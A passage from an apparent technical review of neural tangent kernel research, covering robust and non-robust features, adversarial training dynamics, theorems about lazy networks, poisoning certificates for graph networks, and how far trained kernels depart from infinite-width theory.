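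Real kernels behave in a broadly similar way. Tsilivis and Kempe examined the infinite-width kernels of fully connected networks with up to five layers and convolutional networks with one or two, on cars and planes and on all ten MNIST digits. Among the first 100 features of each kernel, those with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust, and many of the others were useful but not robust.

They also visualised the features by plotting their gradients with respect to the pixels. The first five features looked similar across seven kernels. The fourth seemed to represent the main colour of the image, and the fifth horizontal edges. The useful but non-robust features looked like noise.

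This ordering would explain why networks seem to become less robust as they become more accurate during training. Training first fits the patterns with the largest eigenvalues. In the two-number example, the model learns u a hundred times as fast as v, so if training stops early, the model relies almost entirely on u and is hard to fool.

### Why not keep only the robust features?

In the two-number example, deleting v would make the model robust without reducing its accuracy. Tsilivis and Kempe tried the same approach on real data. They ranked a kernel's features by robustness on validation images, then built new kernels from varying numbers of the most robust features.

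This gave some robustness on cars and planes, especially when they kept an intermediate number of features. On MNIST, which is usually an easy data set, they found no version that was both reasonably accurate and robust. They conclude that the robust features of a normally trained model are unlikely to be enough, and that some form of adversarial training seems necessary, at least for the models they studied.

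Perhaps this happens because the ranking tests each feature separately. Suppose that, for an image with label 1, two features contribute 1 and −0.8 to the output, and an attacker can lower each contribution by 0.3. Neither contribution changes sign, but their sum falls from 0.2 to −0.4. A prediction can therefore be fragile even if every feature passes the test.

### How adversarial training changes the kernel

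Adversarial training alters each batch of images with an attack on the current network, then trains the network on the altered images. To study it, Tsilivis and Kempe left the lazy regime and used small convolutional networks with ordinary parameter settings, each with fewer than a million parameters. They trained the networks for 200 passes through MNIST or CIFAR-10, with and without 20-step PGD attacks. During training, they used three measures to track the empirical kernel on a single batch of about 256 images.

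Kernel distance is one minus the cosine similarity of two kernel matrices, with each matrix treated as a list of numbers. It ignores overall size, so although the toy network's kernel doubled during training, its kernel distance from the start would be zero. The norm measures size and is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The weight on the top 20 eigenvalues is the sum of their squares divided by the sum of the squares of all the eigenvalues.

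| Measure | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel distance | Changes fast at first, then more slowly | Changes more overall, but almost stops after a few passes |
| Norm | Keeps growing until it is orders of magnitude larger | Grows much less |
| Weight on the top 20 eigenvalues | Lower | Rises and stays higher |

Tsilivis and Kempe conclude that adversarial training both changes the robust features and makes the network rely on them more, but their measurements don't fully establish this. They had found robust features at the top of the spectrum for infinite-width kernels, which don't change during training, but they did not attack the individual features of the trained kernels. One result on MNIST fits their explanation. When they trained with FGSM, a one-step attack, instead of PGD, the weight at the top of the spectrum fell below its level in standard training.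 Training with one-step attacks is known to sometimes produce networks that suddenly lose their robustness to stronger attacks.

They also tried to use the early slowdown. They replaced the CIFAR-10 network with its linearisation at the start, after 25 or after 50 passes, and continued adversarial training from there. Training did not collapse, but it seemed to stagnate, and the earlier they linearised, the larger the gap between standard and robust accuracy.

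Loo and colleagues tracked the kernel of a ResNet-18, which has about 11 million parameters, on 500 images from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. Under both standard and adversarial training, the kernel was close to its final form within about 30 passes through the training data, but the two final kernels differed. The adversarial kernel had a higher effective rank, which measures how evenly a matrix's eigenvalues are spread. This seems to contradict the finding that adversarial training puts more weight on the top 20 eigenvalues.

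The two measures can disagree, however. If a 500-image kernel has 60 equal eigenvalues and the rest are zero, its effective rank is 60 and the top 20 eigenvalues account for 33% of the sum of squared eigenvalues. If 20 equal eigenvalues make up 60% of the total and the other 480 share the rest equally, the effective rank is about 140, but the top 20 account for 98% of the sum of squares, because squaring greatly reduces the small eigenvalues' share. The groups also used different networks and attack strengths, so their results are hard to compare directly.

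### A second change late in training

In *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) point out that both earlier studies concentrated on the early part of training. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes and cut the learning rate to a tenth after 100 passes and again after 150, which is standard practice in adversarial training. The kernel settled after about 10 passes and stayed nearly the same until the first cut, when it changed sharply again. Tsilivis and Kempe had kept the learning rate constant, and Loo and colleagues had stopped after 100 passes.

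The adversarial kernel's higher effective rank was temporary. By the end of training, effective rank was similar for standard, PGD and FGSM training, although only the PGD-trained network was robust. Li and colleagues conclude that effective rank does not indicate robustness.

They also found that different training methods produced almost the same kernel early in training but very different ones after the learning rate fell. This suggests that the early passes might not need adversarial examples. To test this, they trained on ordinary images for the first 100 passes and adversarially for the remaining 100, which reduced the training time from 18,000 seconds to 11,500 without a loss of accuracy or robustness. Waiting until pass 140 to start adversarial training reduced it to 8,900 seconds. The result casts doubt on the idea that adversarial training works by teaching a network robust features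 early on.

Li and colleagues found that kernel specialisation was a better indicator of robustness. It measures how much more closely the kernel for each class's output matches that class's labels than the kernels for other outputs do. A value close to 1 on attacked images went with higher robustness, but values on ordinary images showed no such relationship.

*Robust NAS under adversarial training* (2024) also found that the choice of images used to compute the kernel matters. It uses an NTK-based score to predict how well different network designs will perform after adversarial training, and this score predicted performance better when the kernel was computed from attacked images.

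### What a frozen kernel keeps

None of these measurements shows that the kernel itself makes a network robust. Loo and colleagues tested that more directly. They trained a ResNet-18, froze its kernel at parameters θ₀, and trained a new classifier on top of it:

f(x) = ∇f₀(x) · (θ − θ₀)

This is the linearised network without its constant term, so its output starts at zero everywhere. The new classifier can inherit information from the first stage of training only through the kernel. The second stage used either standard training on ordinary images or adversarial training. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for an attack limit of 4/255, averaged over three runs.

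| Frozen kernel | Second stage | Accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | Ordinary images | 34.1% | 0.0% |
| Untrained network | Adversarial | 10.5% | 6.3% |
| After standard training | Ordinary images | 85.1% | 41.4% |
| After standard training | Adversarial | 84.9% | 76.2% |
| After adversarial training | Ordinary images | 79.7% | 55.5% |
| After adversarial training | Adversarial | 81.2% | 57.5% |
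| None (ordinary adversarial training) | – | 81.6% | 51.8% |

A classifier built on the adversarial kernel had a robust accuracy of 55.5%, slightly more than the adversarially trained network, even though the second stage used no adversarial examples. Freezing the kernel after only 10 passes of adversarial training gave a robust accuracy of 62.1%. With perturbations limited to 8/255, the adversarial kernel again did better than ordinary adversarial training, by 49.2% to 35.8%.

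A normally trained ResNet-18 has essentially no robust accuracy against these attacks, but a classifier built on its kernel (the standard kernel) had 41.4%, with a standard deviation of almost 10 points over three runs. Adversarial training on the same frozen kernel raised this to 76.2%, the best result in the study. Loo and colleagues say they have no clear explanation. They suggest that learning the features first and robustness afterwards might work better than learning both at once, or that adversarial training is more stable when the features can't change.

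Another possibility is that the attack was too weak. PGD follows the slope of the loss, and a classifier can have misleading slopes without being robust. Loo and colleagues acknowledge that the attack was designed for ordinary networks and is unproven against linearised ones. They also found that adversarial examples made for the frozen-kernel classifiers were much less effective against fully trained networks. They take this as a sign that the two kinds of classifier use different features, but it could also mean that PGD failed to find good adversarial examples. Attacks that don't rely on slopes could help settle the question.

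The robustness is also fragile. They took the network with 10 passes of adversarial training and repeated the second stage with ordinary gradient descent, which lets the kernel change. With a very low learning rate, the kernel distance was only 0.014, but robust accuracy fell from 62.1% to 45.0%. Either the robustness depends on keeping the kernel almost completely fixed, or PGD works better on networks that aren't linearised.

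### Do networks really use non-robust features?

Recent work supports the distinction between robust and non-robust features without using a kernel. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the experiment with apparently mislabelled images on five medical data sets. They used images of 32 × 32 pixels and a WideResNet-16-8, a residual network with about 11 million parameters. On all five data sets, a network trained only on non-robust features did well above chance on ordinary test images. On tissue images with nine classes, for example, its accuracy was 59%, compared with 11% for guessing and 89% for a normally trained network.

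Adversarial training, which discourages the use of non-robust features, reduced accuracy on the tissue images to 76%. But when Mouton and colleagues corrupted the test images with noise, blurring and similar changes, the adversarially trained network was right 46% of the time and the normal one 25%. The features that make a network easy to attack may also make it vulnerable to some kinds of distribution shift. The researchers didn't compute a kernel, so their results don't show where these features lie in its spectrum.

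*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the non-robust features are. The earlier evidence that they are useful came only from networks that learn to classify labelled images. The paper argues that a truly useful feature should also help networks that learn in other ways, such as without labels, and that non-robust features don't meet this standard. This objection matters less for the kernel's features, which Tsilivis and Kempe define for one classification task.

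A rival explanation is superposition, in which a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) describes how this could make a network vulnerable. Activating one feature slightly activates those it overlaps with, and the network learns biases that suppress this interference while it is small. An attacker can change many features slightly so that their interference adds up. If 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.05, raising all of them by 0.1 raises the target by 0.5.

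*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) tested this idea in toy models and vision transformers. Its experiments show that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but not that it is necessary. The two explanations could both be partly right. Tsilivis and Kempe's infinite-width kernels have non-robust features without learning a representation, so superposition in a learned representation can't be the only cause. But these kernels can't be used to study a weakness that a network acquires by learning overlapping features.

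### Larger networks

Tsilivis and Kempe say they visualised features only for fairly simple models because the kernel's derivatives take a lot of computation. This is an obstacle for infinite-width kernels, where a program has to differentiate the kernel value between the image and every training example. An empirical kernel avoids this because each feature, like a whole prediction, reduces to a single list of numbers.

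Loo and colleagues used such lists to visualise the top eigenvectors of a ResNet-18's kernel, by searching for images whose gradients point in the same direction. For an untrained network, the images looked like noise. After standard training they showed hints of edges, and after adversarial training they clearly resembled particular classes. The eigenvectors came from only 500 images, because computing the kernel for the full data set would have taken too much computation.

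*Robust Feature Inference* (Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to testing the spectral account on large networks. It presents a method for making a trained network more robust. The method finds the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix of the last-layer features, scores each one for every class, and removes the low-scoring directions from the final layer's weights, without slowing the network down. Singh and colleagues report consistent gains in robustness on networks as large as ResNet-50 and WideResNet-50-2, and on data sets including ImageNet. They also prove a version of Tsilivis and Kempe's observation for NTK features.

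However, the method uses only the last-layer kernel, and its score does not directly measure fragility. The score for a direction is its eigenvalue multiplied by the square of the class's weight along it. In the two-number example, this gives 1 × 0.5² = 0.25 for u and 0.01 × 5² = 0.25 for v, so the method would treat them as equally robust. The gains show that removing some directions can help, but they are only indirect evidence about which directions are fragile.

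Nobody seems to have repeated the full analysis on a large network, which would mean computing the main eigenvectors of its complete NTK and attacking each feature separately. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) still describes the adversarial robustness of normally trained NTK models as largely unexplored. Mahowald and colleagues attribute this gap to the amount of computation, but a program can find the main eigenvectors using only kernel-vector products. If the top 100 took 200 products, at about a minute each, the calculation would take three to four hours for one output of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Attacking the 100 features on a few thousand images would add little time. Real hardware would be slower, and features with very small eigenvalues would be harder to compute, but an ordinary research group could easily run the analysis.

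However, the analysis would describe a linearised ResNet-50, not necessarily the original. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) calls it an open question whether the kernel regime is relevant to networks used in practice. In the frozen-kernel experiments, a normally trained ResNet-18 had 0% robust accuracy, while a classifier built on its kernel appeared to have 41%. If that difference is real, a kernel's features can be much more robust than the network they came from.

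## What can be proved about robustness when a network behaves like its kernel?

In the lazy regime, a network's weights stay so close to their random starting values that researchers can prove results about every network training could produce. Some proofs show that an attacker can easily fool lazy networks. Others guarantee that a prediction would stay the same even if someone had tampered with the training data.

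### One step is enough

*Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) proves that small changes to an input can flip the predictions of lazy networks with one hidden layer of m ReLU units. The input weights start as independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and the output weights are fixed at random to 1/√m or −1/√m. A network counts as lazy here if each unit's input weight vector has moved at most a constant divided by √m from its starting value. For any given input with d values and length 1, a single step along the gradient of the output with respect to the input very probably flips the prediction of every lazy network. The step's length is a constant divided by √d, so it is small when the input has many values.

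A linear model with 784 random weights, one for each pixel of a handwritten digit, shows how a small change to the input can change the sign of the output. Its output for an input of length 1 is typically about 1 in size, but its slope has length √784, or 28. Moving the input by 1/28 against the slope therefore changes the output by 1, which is often enough to change its sign.

For the ReLU network, the proof shows that the output has roughly constant size, the slope has length at least √d/4, and the slope hardly changes over such a short step. Lazy training can't remove the slope, because the weights move so little that only about √m of the m units can switch on or off for a given input. The result also covers adversarial training, since it holds for every lazy network, whatever method produced it. An earlier proof that adversarial training works in wide networks relied on the assumption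 that a robust network exists close to the starting point, and Wang and colleagues suggest this assumption may be wrong.

The steep slope comes from the random function the network computes before training. By the same steps of the proof, training adds a function whose slope is at most a constant. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a lazy network with its initial output subtracted, or the kernel regression prediction, which averages over random starts. Both can still be fragile for other reasons. Loo and colleagues' classifier, for example, used an untrained kernel and was fragile after training on ordinary images.

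The theorem also requires a width between d^2.4 and a constant times e^(d^0.24). For 784 pixels, the lower limit is about 9 million units, while e^(d^0.24) is about 141. The unspecified constant would have to be above 60,000 for any width to qualify.

But the conclusion seems to hold well outside this range. Wang and colleagues trained lazy networks with 1,000 to 100,000 units to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, shrinking the images to as few as 25 pixels. The smallest change that flipped a prediction was roughly proportional to 1/√d, consistent with the theorem. They then trained networks of width 1,000 adversarially while forcing the weights to stay near their starting values. Robust accuracy dropped to zero for changes slightly longer than 5/√d (18% of the image's length at full resolution).

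For changes of length 0.2, networks became completely robust to PGD attacks once each unit's weights could move slightly further than 25/√m. At width 1,000, this distance is less than 3% of the weights' starting length. So on this easy task, a network needed to go only slightly beyond the lazy regime to become robust.

### Does width help?

*Robustness in deep learning* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) measures how much a network's output changes on average when an input moves in a random direction. This is a much milder test than an attack, because a random change has only about 1/√d of the effect of an equally long change along the gradient, where d is the number of input dimensions. A network can therefore do well on this measure and still be easy to fool.

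They prove an upper bound for lazy, fully connected ReLU networks with L layers of width m, o outputs and inputs of length 1. With He initialisation, a common choice of starting scale for ReLU networks, the average change per unit of movement is at most about

√(L³m/d) e^(−m/L³) + √(o/d)

The first term grows with the width m until m reaches L³/2, which is 500 units for a ten-layer network, and then shrinks towards zero. The second term doesn't depend on width. This makes sense because a wide random layer roughly preserves the length of a small change passing through it, and lazy training hardly alters the layers.

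The newer bound shows that, on average, sensitivity doesn't grow with width. Earlier papers concluded that width harms robustness because their upper bounds grow as √m, but a growing upper bound doesn't prove that sensitivity itself grows. In tests on MNIST with 16 to 16,384 units per layer, sensitivity rose with width and then fell.

The results for very wide lazy networks are therefore consistent, in that extra width neither protects such a network nor makes it much more vulnerable. In Zhu and colleagues' analysis, average sensitivity levels off as width grows, and in Wang and colleagues' analysis, the length of a successful adversarial step depends on the number of input values, not on the width.

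The effect of depth depends on how the weights are initialised. The bound grows with depth under He initialisation. LeCun initialisation halves the variance of the weights, and the bound then falls by a factor of √2 per layer, which makes it 16 times smaller for ten layers. But the network's outputs shrink by about the same factor, so the network may be no harder to fool. Zhu and colleagues also point out that the weaker signal makes deep networks with LeCun initialisation hard to train.

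Outside the lazy regime, they prove that width improves average robustness in networks with one hidden layer. The proof covers only early training from very small weights, when the network may not have learned much. In their experiments, non-lazy networks were much less sensitive than lazy ones.

### Why long adversarial training can undo itself

During adversarial training, robust accuracy on new images often peaks and then declines, a problem called robust overfitting. In *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs*, Fu and Wang (2023) explain it by extending the formula for lazy training. They study fully connected networks of any depth with smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU. Their attacker follows the slope of the loss for a fixed time, at a rate that sets the strength of the attack, instead of searching within a fixed limit ε.

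They assume that the accumulated slopes of the loss stay bounded. Over any fixed training time, the network then approaches its linearisation as the number of input values and the widths of the layers go to infinity. With squared error, its average prediction is

fₜ(x) = K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ (I − e^(−K(X, X) Ξ(t))) Y

This is the formula for ordinary training, except that a diagonal matrix, Ξ(t), replaces the training time t. Each training image therefore has its own effective training time. If the attack always triples the error on an image, that image's effective training time is 3t.

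Adversarial training changes only how quickly the network fits each image. After long enough training, the exponential term vanishes and the prediction becomes K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ Y, the same as with ordinary training. The robustness from adversarial training is then lost, which would explain why stopping early helps. The argument requires fairly weak attacks.

The explanation also depends on how Fu and Wang model the attacker. The attack starts at the original image and follows the slope of the loss, which is zero once the network fits that image exactly. From then on, the attacker finds no adversarial examples, and adversarial training is the same as ordinary training. PGD attacks often start from a random point near the image, so they can still find adversarial examples. Li and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-18 was still robust after 200 passes, but its kernel changed during training,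 whereas the theory assumes a fixed kernel. The explanation may therefore cover only part of what happens in ordinary networks.

Fu and Wang tested whether tuning the clocks can make a model robust. They built infinite-width kernels from 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and tuned the clocks on attacked versions of 2,000 other images. The table gives the robust accuracy for an attack limit of 4/255.

| Network | Ordinary kernel regression | Kernel with tuned clocks | Finite network, adversarial training |
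|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 5 layers | 16.2% | 29.0% | 28.7% |
| Fully connected, 10 layers | 24.4% | 30.9% | 10.0% |
| Convolutional, 5 layers | 8.0% | 30.5% | 20.1% |

Tuning the clocks clearly helped. The kernels' advantage over finite networks is less meaningful, because adversarial training left the ten-layer network no better than guessing.

### Replacing training with a support vector machine

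In data poisoning, an attacker alters the training data, which can change how the network later classifies an image or document that the attacker never touched. A certificate against poisoning is a proof that no change to the training data within a stated limit could flip a particular prediction. This is hard to prove because each possible change would produce a different trained network.

The kernel makes the problem manageable. Suppose we train an infinitely wide network with the hinge loss, which penalises any example whose score isn't at least 1 on the correct side of zero, and also penalise large weights in the last layer. The network then makes the same predictions as a support vector machine (SVM), a classical type of classifier, that uses the NTK. For labels of 1 and −1, the SVM predicts the sign of

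Σ yᵢ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

where training chooses a weight αᵢ between 0 and a cap C for each example.

For example, take an SVM with the toy network's kernel, 2xx′ for positive inputs, and a cap of 0.01 on each weight. The training inputs are 2, 2 and 3, all with the label 1. The cap is low enough that every weight reaches it, so the score at the input 1 is 0.01 × (4 + 4 + 6) = 0.14. If an attacker flips the label of the input 3, the score falls to 0.02. Flipping the label of either 2 gives 0.06. The prediction is therefore certified against any single flip. It is not certified against two, because flipping the labels of the 3 and one of the 2s gives −0.06.

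The weights generally change when the labels do, but simple rules determine them. An example whose score is above 1 on its correct side gets a weight of 0, one that falls short of 1 gets the full weight C, and one at exactly 1 can have any weight in between. We can write these rules as linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be 0 or 1. We then add a variable for each label and solve the resulting mixed-integer linear program to find the permitted labels that push the score furthest towards the wrong side. If even this worst score stays on the original side of zero, no permitted attack can change the prediction.

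*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach for flipped labels. The program contains products of labels and weights, but each label has only two possible values, so linear inequalities can replace the products without approximation. The certificate is exact, meaning that if it fails, a successful attack exists.

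*Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) had already covered attacks that alter training inputs, including backdoors, in which the attacker also alters the test input. These attacks change the kernel values, so the optimization program multiplies two quantities that can both vary continuously. To handle this, the paper replaces each kernel value with a range. The ranges allow combinations of values that no real attack could produce, so certified predictions are still safe, but the method may fail to certify other safe predictions. Compared with actual attacks, the certificate was tight for small changes and looser for large ones.

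### What the certificates show on small graphs

Both groups tested graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network, such as the papers in the citation networks Cora-ML and Citeseer. These tasks often have few labelled nodes, which suits the method because the program grows with the number of labels.

| Attack | Data set | Nodes | Training labels | Time per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
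| Inputs | Cora-ML, 2 classes | 1,235 | 20 | Seconds to a minute |
| Inputs | Cora-ML, 7 classes | 2,995 | 140 | A minute to 10 hours |
| Labels | Cora-ML, 2 classes | 1,245 | 20 | Seconds to minutes |
| Labels | Citeseer, 6 classes | 2,110 | 120 | 1 to 30 minutes |

The largest graph in either study was a two-class subset of WikiCS, with 4,660 nodes and 72,806 links. Gosch and colleagues certified some predictions even when the attacker could slightly alter every labelled node. All the graph networks did better in that test than a network that ignored the links.

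For flipped labels, certified accuracy is the share of test nodes that the model classifies correctly under every permitted attack. On two-class Cora-ML with one flip among the 20 labels, it was 79.1% for APPNP, the best graph network, and 22.7% for a network that ignored the links. With four flips, it was zero for every network. On Citeseer, a standard graph convolutional network (GCN) was 66% accurate, but its certified accuracy was 10.7% against one flip among 120 labels and zero against two. Because the certificate is exact, these low figures reflect real weaknesses of the infinitely wide model rather than a loose proof.

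These figures apply when the attacker can choose different flips for each test node. In practice, the attacker has to use one poisoned data set for all of them, so Sabanayagam and colleagues also calculate a collective certificate for 50 test nodes together. On two-class Cora-ML, at least 86.4% of the GCN's predictions stayed the same after one flip, 55.6% after two, 43.6% after four or five and 41.6% after six.

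They don't know why the decline almost stops. One possibility is that a few flips can make the model assign nearly every node to one class, but changing the nodes already in that class would require many more flips.

### Cost and width are separate limits

The kernel takes little computation here, with fewer than 5 million entries for all 2,110 nodes of Citeseer. The integer program is the difficult part because the time to solve it can grow exponentially with the number of labels, so a faster way to compute the NTK would hardly help. For two-class Cora-ML, the collective certificate took 4.2 hours on average and up to three days. For Cora-ML with all seven classes, the exact label certificate took too long to compute. A looser version took about 20 minutes per node and, on Citeseer, gave almost the same results as the exact one.

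With only 20 labels, trying every combination of flips may be faster than solving the integer program. There are 60,460 ways to flip at most six labels, and the kernel doesn't depend on the labels, so retraining the small SVM for every combination should take minutes. This would give both the individual and the collective certificates. Sabanayagam and colleagues call such an exhaustive search infeasible beyond one or two flips. That is true for Citeseer, where flipping six of the 120 labels allows more than 10¹³ combinations, but not for their two-class experiments.

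The certificates hold exactly for an infinitely wide network, an assumption that more computation can't remove, and all the reported results are for that limit. For a finite network whose narrowest layer has width w, the output very probably differs from the SVM's by at most a constant times ln(w)/√w. Ignoring the constant, this is 0.22 at width 1,000 and 0.014 at width 1 million. In the toy example, the score after the worst single flip was only 0.02, so even a small difference could matter. Nobody has calculated the constant, so the theory can't certify any particular trained network.

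*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) avoids the integer program by dividing up the labels. Methods of this kind, which work at any width, train a separate classifier on each part of the data and take a vote, so one flipped label can affect only one vote. On two-class Cora-ML, the paper reports nearly the same certified accuracy as the exact method when the attacker can flip 5% of the labels, and higher certified accuracy at 10%. The method can exceed an exact certificate because it certifies a different model. It also handles graphs with orders of magnitude more nodes and classes, but its guarantee applies to the vote and not to a single network trained on all the data.

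## Does the kernel still describe a network that has learned its own features?

The poisoning certificates apply to an infinitely wide network, whose kernel never changes. In an ordinary network, training changes the kernel, and a faster way of computing it would not prevent that. Whether unlimited computing power would make the kernel trustworthy for large networks depends on which of these claims a method relies on:

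- The fixed-kernel claim: the infinite-width kernel, or the empirical kernel at the start, describes the whole of training.
- The trained-kernel claim: the empirical kernel at the end of training describes how the network behaves near its final parameters.
- The feature claim: the kernel's main eigenvectors correspond to meaningful features of the data.

| Use | Fixed-kernel claim | Trained-kernel claim | Feature claim |
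|---|---|---|---|
| Shift detection | Feature Space Singularity, TULiP | – | GradPCA, for classes only |
| Uncertainty | He and colleagues' corrected ensembles, random network distillation | Linearised Laplace, NUQLS, the surrogate kernel | – |
| Robustness | Wang and colleagues' theorem, Fu and Wang's formula, the poisoning certificates | Loo and colleagues' frozen-kernel classifiers | Tsilivis and Kempe's robust and non-robust features |

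GradNorm doesn't rely on any of these claims, since it only multiplies a feature term by a probability term. Cheng and Xie's two-sample test uses the kernel of an untrained network, but trains the network so briefly that the kernel changes little.

### How fast the kernel changes

In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) tested whether the kernel stays fixed by tracking it during ordinary training. They trained a small ResNet-20 for 200 passes through CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 and measured every 0.4 passes how far the kernel had moved since the previous measurement. The kernel changed very quickly for the first two or three passes, then kept changing at a slower, steady speed for the rest of training. It also slowed down when they kept the learning rate constant, so cuts to the learning rate did not cause the slowdown.

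They also interrupted training at various points, replaced the network with its linearisation at that point, and continued training. Linearising after three or four passes gave at most a third of the error of linearising at the start. Linearising after 30 to 90 passes worked about as well as ordinary training for all 200 passes.

These results slightly overstate the accuracy of the linearised networks, because Fort and colleagues used the test error to choose when to stop training them. A linearised network also keeps the outputs that the real network had learned by the point of linearisation, so its accuracy isn't due to the kernel alone. Loo and colleagues' frozen-kernel classifiers give cleaner evidence because their outputs started from zero. These classifiers were still far more accurate with a trained network's kernel than with an untrained network's.

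The fixed-kernel claim therefore fails for these networks, and more computing power would only give a more exact description of a much worse classifier.

The theory assumes both infinite width and very small training steps, and either assumption could fail. To separate them, Fort and colleagues continued training the real network from the same points, but with the smallest learning rate that would still let it converge in 1,000 passes. During the first few passes, the real network still did better than its linearisation, so small steps alone don't make the theory accurate. After that, the two did about equally well, but ordinary training with larger steps beat both until somewhere between pass 30 and pass 90.

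### The learning rate shapes the kernel

A large step size η limits which kernels a trained network can end up with. Near a solution, each step of gradient descent with squared error multiplies the error along a kernel eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by about 1 − ηλ. If λ is larger than 2/η, the error grows and training can't settle at that solution.

Suppose the toy network is learning to output 2 for the input 1. Any positive a₁ and w₁ whose product is 2 give this output, and the kernel value K(1, 1) is a₁² + w₁². If both weights are √2, the kernel value is 4. If they are 4 and 0.5, it is 16.25. With a learning rate of 0.3, a small error shrinks to a fifth of its size at each step near the first solution, but almost quadruples near the second. The two solutions give the same outputs for all positive inputs, but only the first is stable at this learning rate.

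In larger networks, gradient descent often raises the top eigenvalue until it reaches about this limit and then hovers around it. Researchers call this the edge of stability. Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025), in *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, studied what happens to the eigenvectors there. They measured how well the kernel matches the labels with

alignment = YᵀKY / (‖Y‖² ‖K‖)

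where K is the Gram matrix and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For two classes labelled 1 and −1, the alignment is 1 if every kernel value is the same positive number within a class and minus that number between classes.

The experiments trained a four-layer fully connected network and a small vision transformer on about 2,000 CIFAR-10 images from two classes, using several learning rates but reaching roughly the same final loss. Larger learning rates produced kernels better aligned with the labels, with more of the label pattern along the top eigenvectors. Most of the improvement came while the sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss, was falling. With squared error, the sharpness is nearly proportional to the kernel's top eigenvalue. In one stretch of the fully connected network's training, alignment rose by 0.0048 per step for six steps while sharpness fell,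 then dropped by 0.0014 per step for 15 steps while sharpness rose.

Jiang and colleagues explain this with a two-layer network that has no nonlinearity. After a short time, its hidden layer effectively represents a single direction. The outputs on the training set are then cv, where v lists what the hidden layer computes for each input and c is the size of the output weights. The kernel is

K = c²XᵀX + vvᵀ

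with one training input in each column of X. Once the network fits the labels, v equals Y/c (with Y as a column), and the kernel becomes c²XᵀX + YYᵀ/c². The first part depends on the inputs, and the second is the pattern of the labels. A smaller c shrinks the first part and enlarges the second. Their analysis identifies the periods of falling sharpness as one cause of the shift towards the labels.

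The infinite-width formula leaves out the labels and the learning rate, so it can't predict the kernel a network ends up with. GradPCA needs a kernel with a clear class structure, so it might work better on networks trained with large steps, though Jiang and colleagues did not test any detectors.

### Would wider networks obey the theory?

With unlimited computing power, researchers could make networks wide enough for the kernel to stay fixed, but the networks would have to be extremely wide. The theory is usually stated as giving an error of about one over the square root of the width. *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi, 2023) points out that this leaves out a strong dependence on depth. One proof requires the width to grow as the sixth power of the depth. Ignoring the constant, a ten-layer network would need a million units per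 layer, and therefore a trillion weights between each pair of adjacent hidden layers. Many proofs also require the width to grow with a power of the number of training examples.

Wenger and colleagues tested several consequences of the theory at practical widths, including one about natural gradient descent, an optimiser that uses curvature to choose its steps. A theorem guarantees that it converges quickly if the gradients of the outputs hardly change within a certain distance of the starting parameters, and sets a limit of 1/2 on a measure of this change. A network with one hidden layer exceeded the limit even with 10 million units and only 16 training examples. A ten-layer WideResNet trained on 400 CIFAR-10 images exceeded it by many orders of magnitude, and adding images made the result worse.

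This shows that the guarantee doesn't apply, but it is weaker evidence about actual training. The theorem's condition covers every direction in which the parameters could move, and Wenger and colleagues checked it in random directions. Training follows one path, along which the gradients might change less.

Their experiments on forgetting measured how far the parameters moved during training. If training is lazy, learning a new task should barely move the parameters, so wide networks should forget less. This was true of a network with one hidden layer trained on rotated digits, whose relative parameter change approached zero as they widened it. The parameters of WideResNets still moved far, even at widths greater than people normally use. When the WideResNets trained only briefly on each task, the wider ones forgot less, but mainly because they had learned less to begin with. After full training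 on each task, extra width no longer reduced forgetting.

A network wide enough for the theory to hold might not be worth building, because under the scaling the theory requires, extra width tends to remove the feature learning that makes networks useful. Chizat and colleagues' lazily trained image classifier was 28 percentage points less accurate than the same network with ordinary training.

St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, argue that the contrast between lazy training and feature learning is too simple. In a very wide network, each hidden unit's activity barely changes during training, but the combined change across all units does not vanish. If a layer has a million units and each one's activity changes by 0.001, the list of activities moves a distance of 1. They observe such movement in the last hidden layer of wide ReLU networks and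 prove that this layer's activities do not stay constant.

This explains how a lazy network can learn, but it doesn't show that the kernel stays fixed in ordinary networks. If each of the million units has an activity of about 1, the list of activities has a Euclidean length of about 1,000, so a movement of 1 changes it by only 0.1%. That can change the output a lot while leaving the similarity between two inputs almost the same. The kernels that Fort and colleagues tracked changed far more than that.

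Depth creates another problem, even at infinite width. As a fully connected ReLU network gets deeper, its infinite-width kernel approaches the same value for every pair of different inputs. A new input is then equally similar to every training example, so kernel regression makes the same prediction for all new inputs. St-Arnaud and colleagues prove that kernel regression can avoid this if depth grows slowly enough with the size of the data set and training stops at a suitable time. They also describe earlier results showing that when a network is deep relative to its width, its empirical kernel varies greatly from one random initialization to the next. A large computer could calculate either kernel exactly, but the infinite-width kernel would be uninformative without the right stopping time, and the empirical kernel would describe only one random initialization.

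### Using the kernel after training

Methods that use the empirical kernel of a trained network, however, don't need the kernel to stay constant during training. By the end of training, the kernel contains the features that the network has learned, and these methods only need that final kernel to describe the network well enough.

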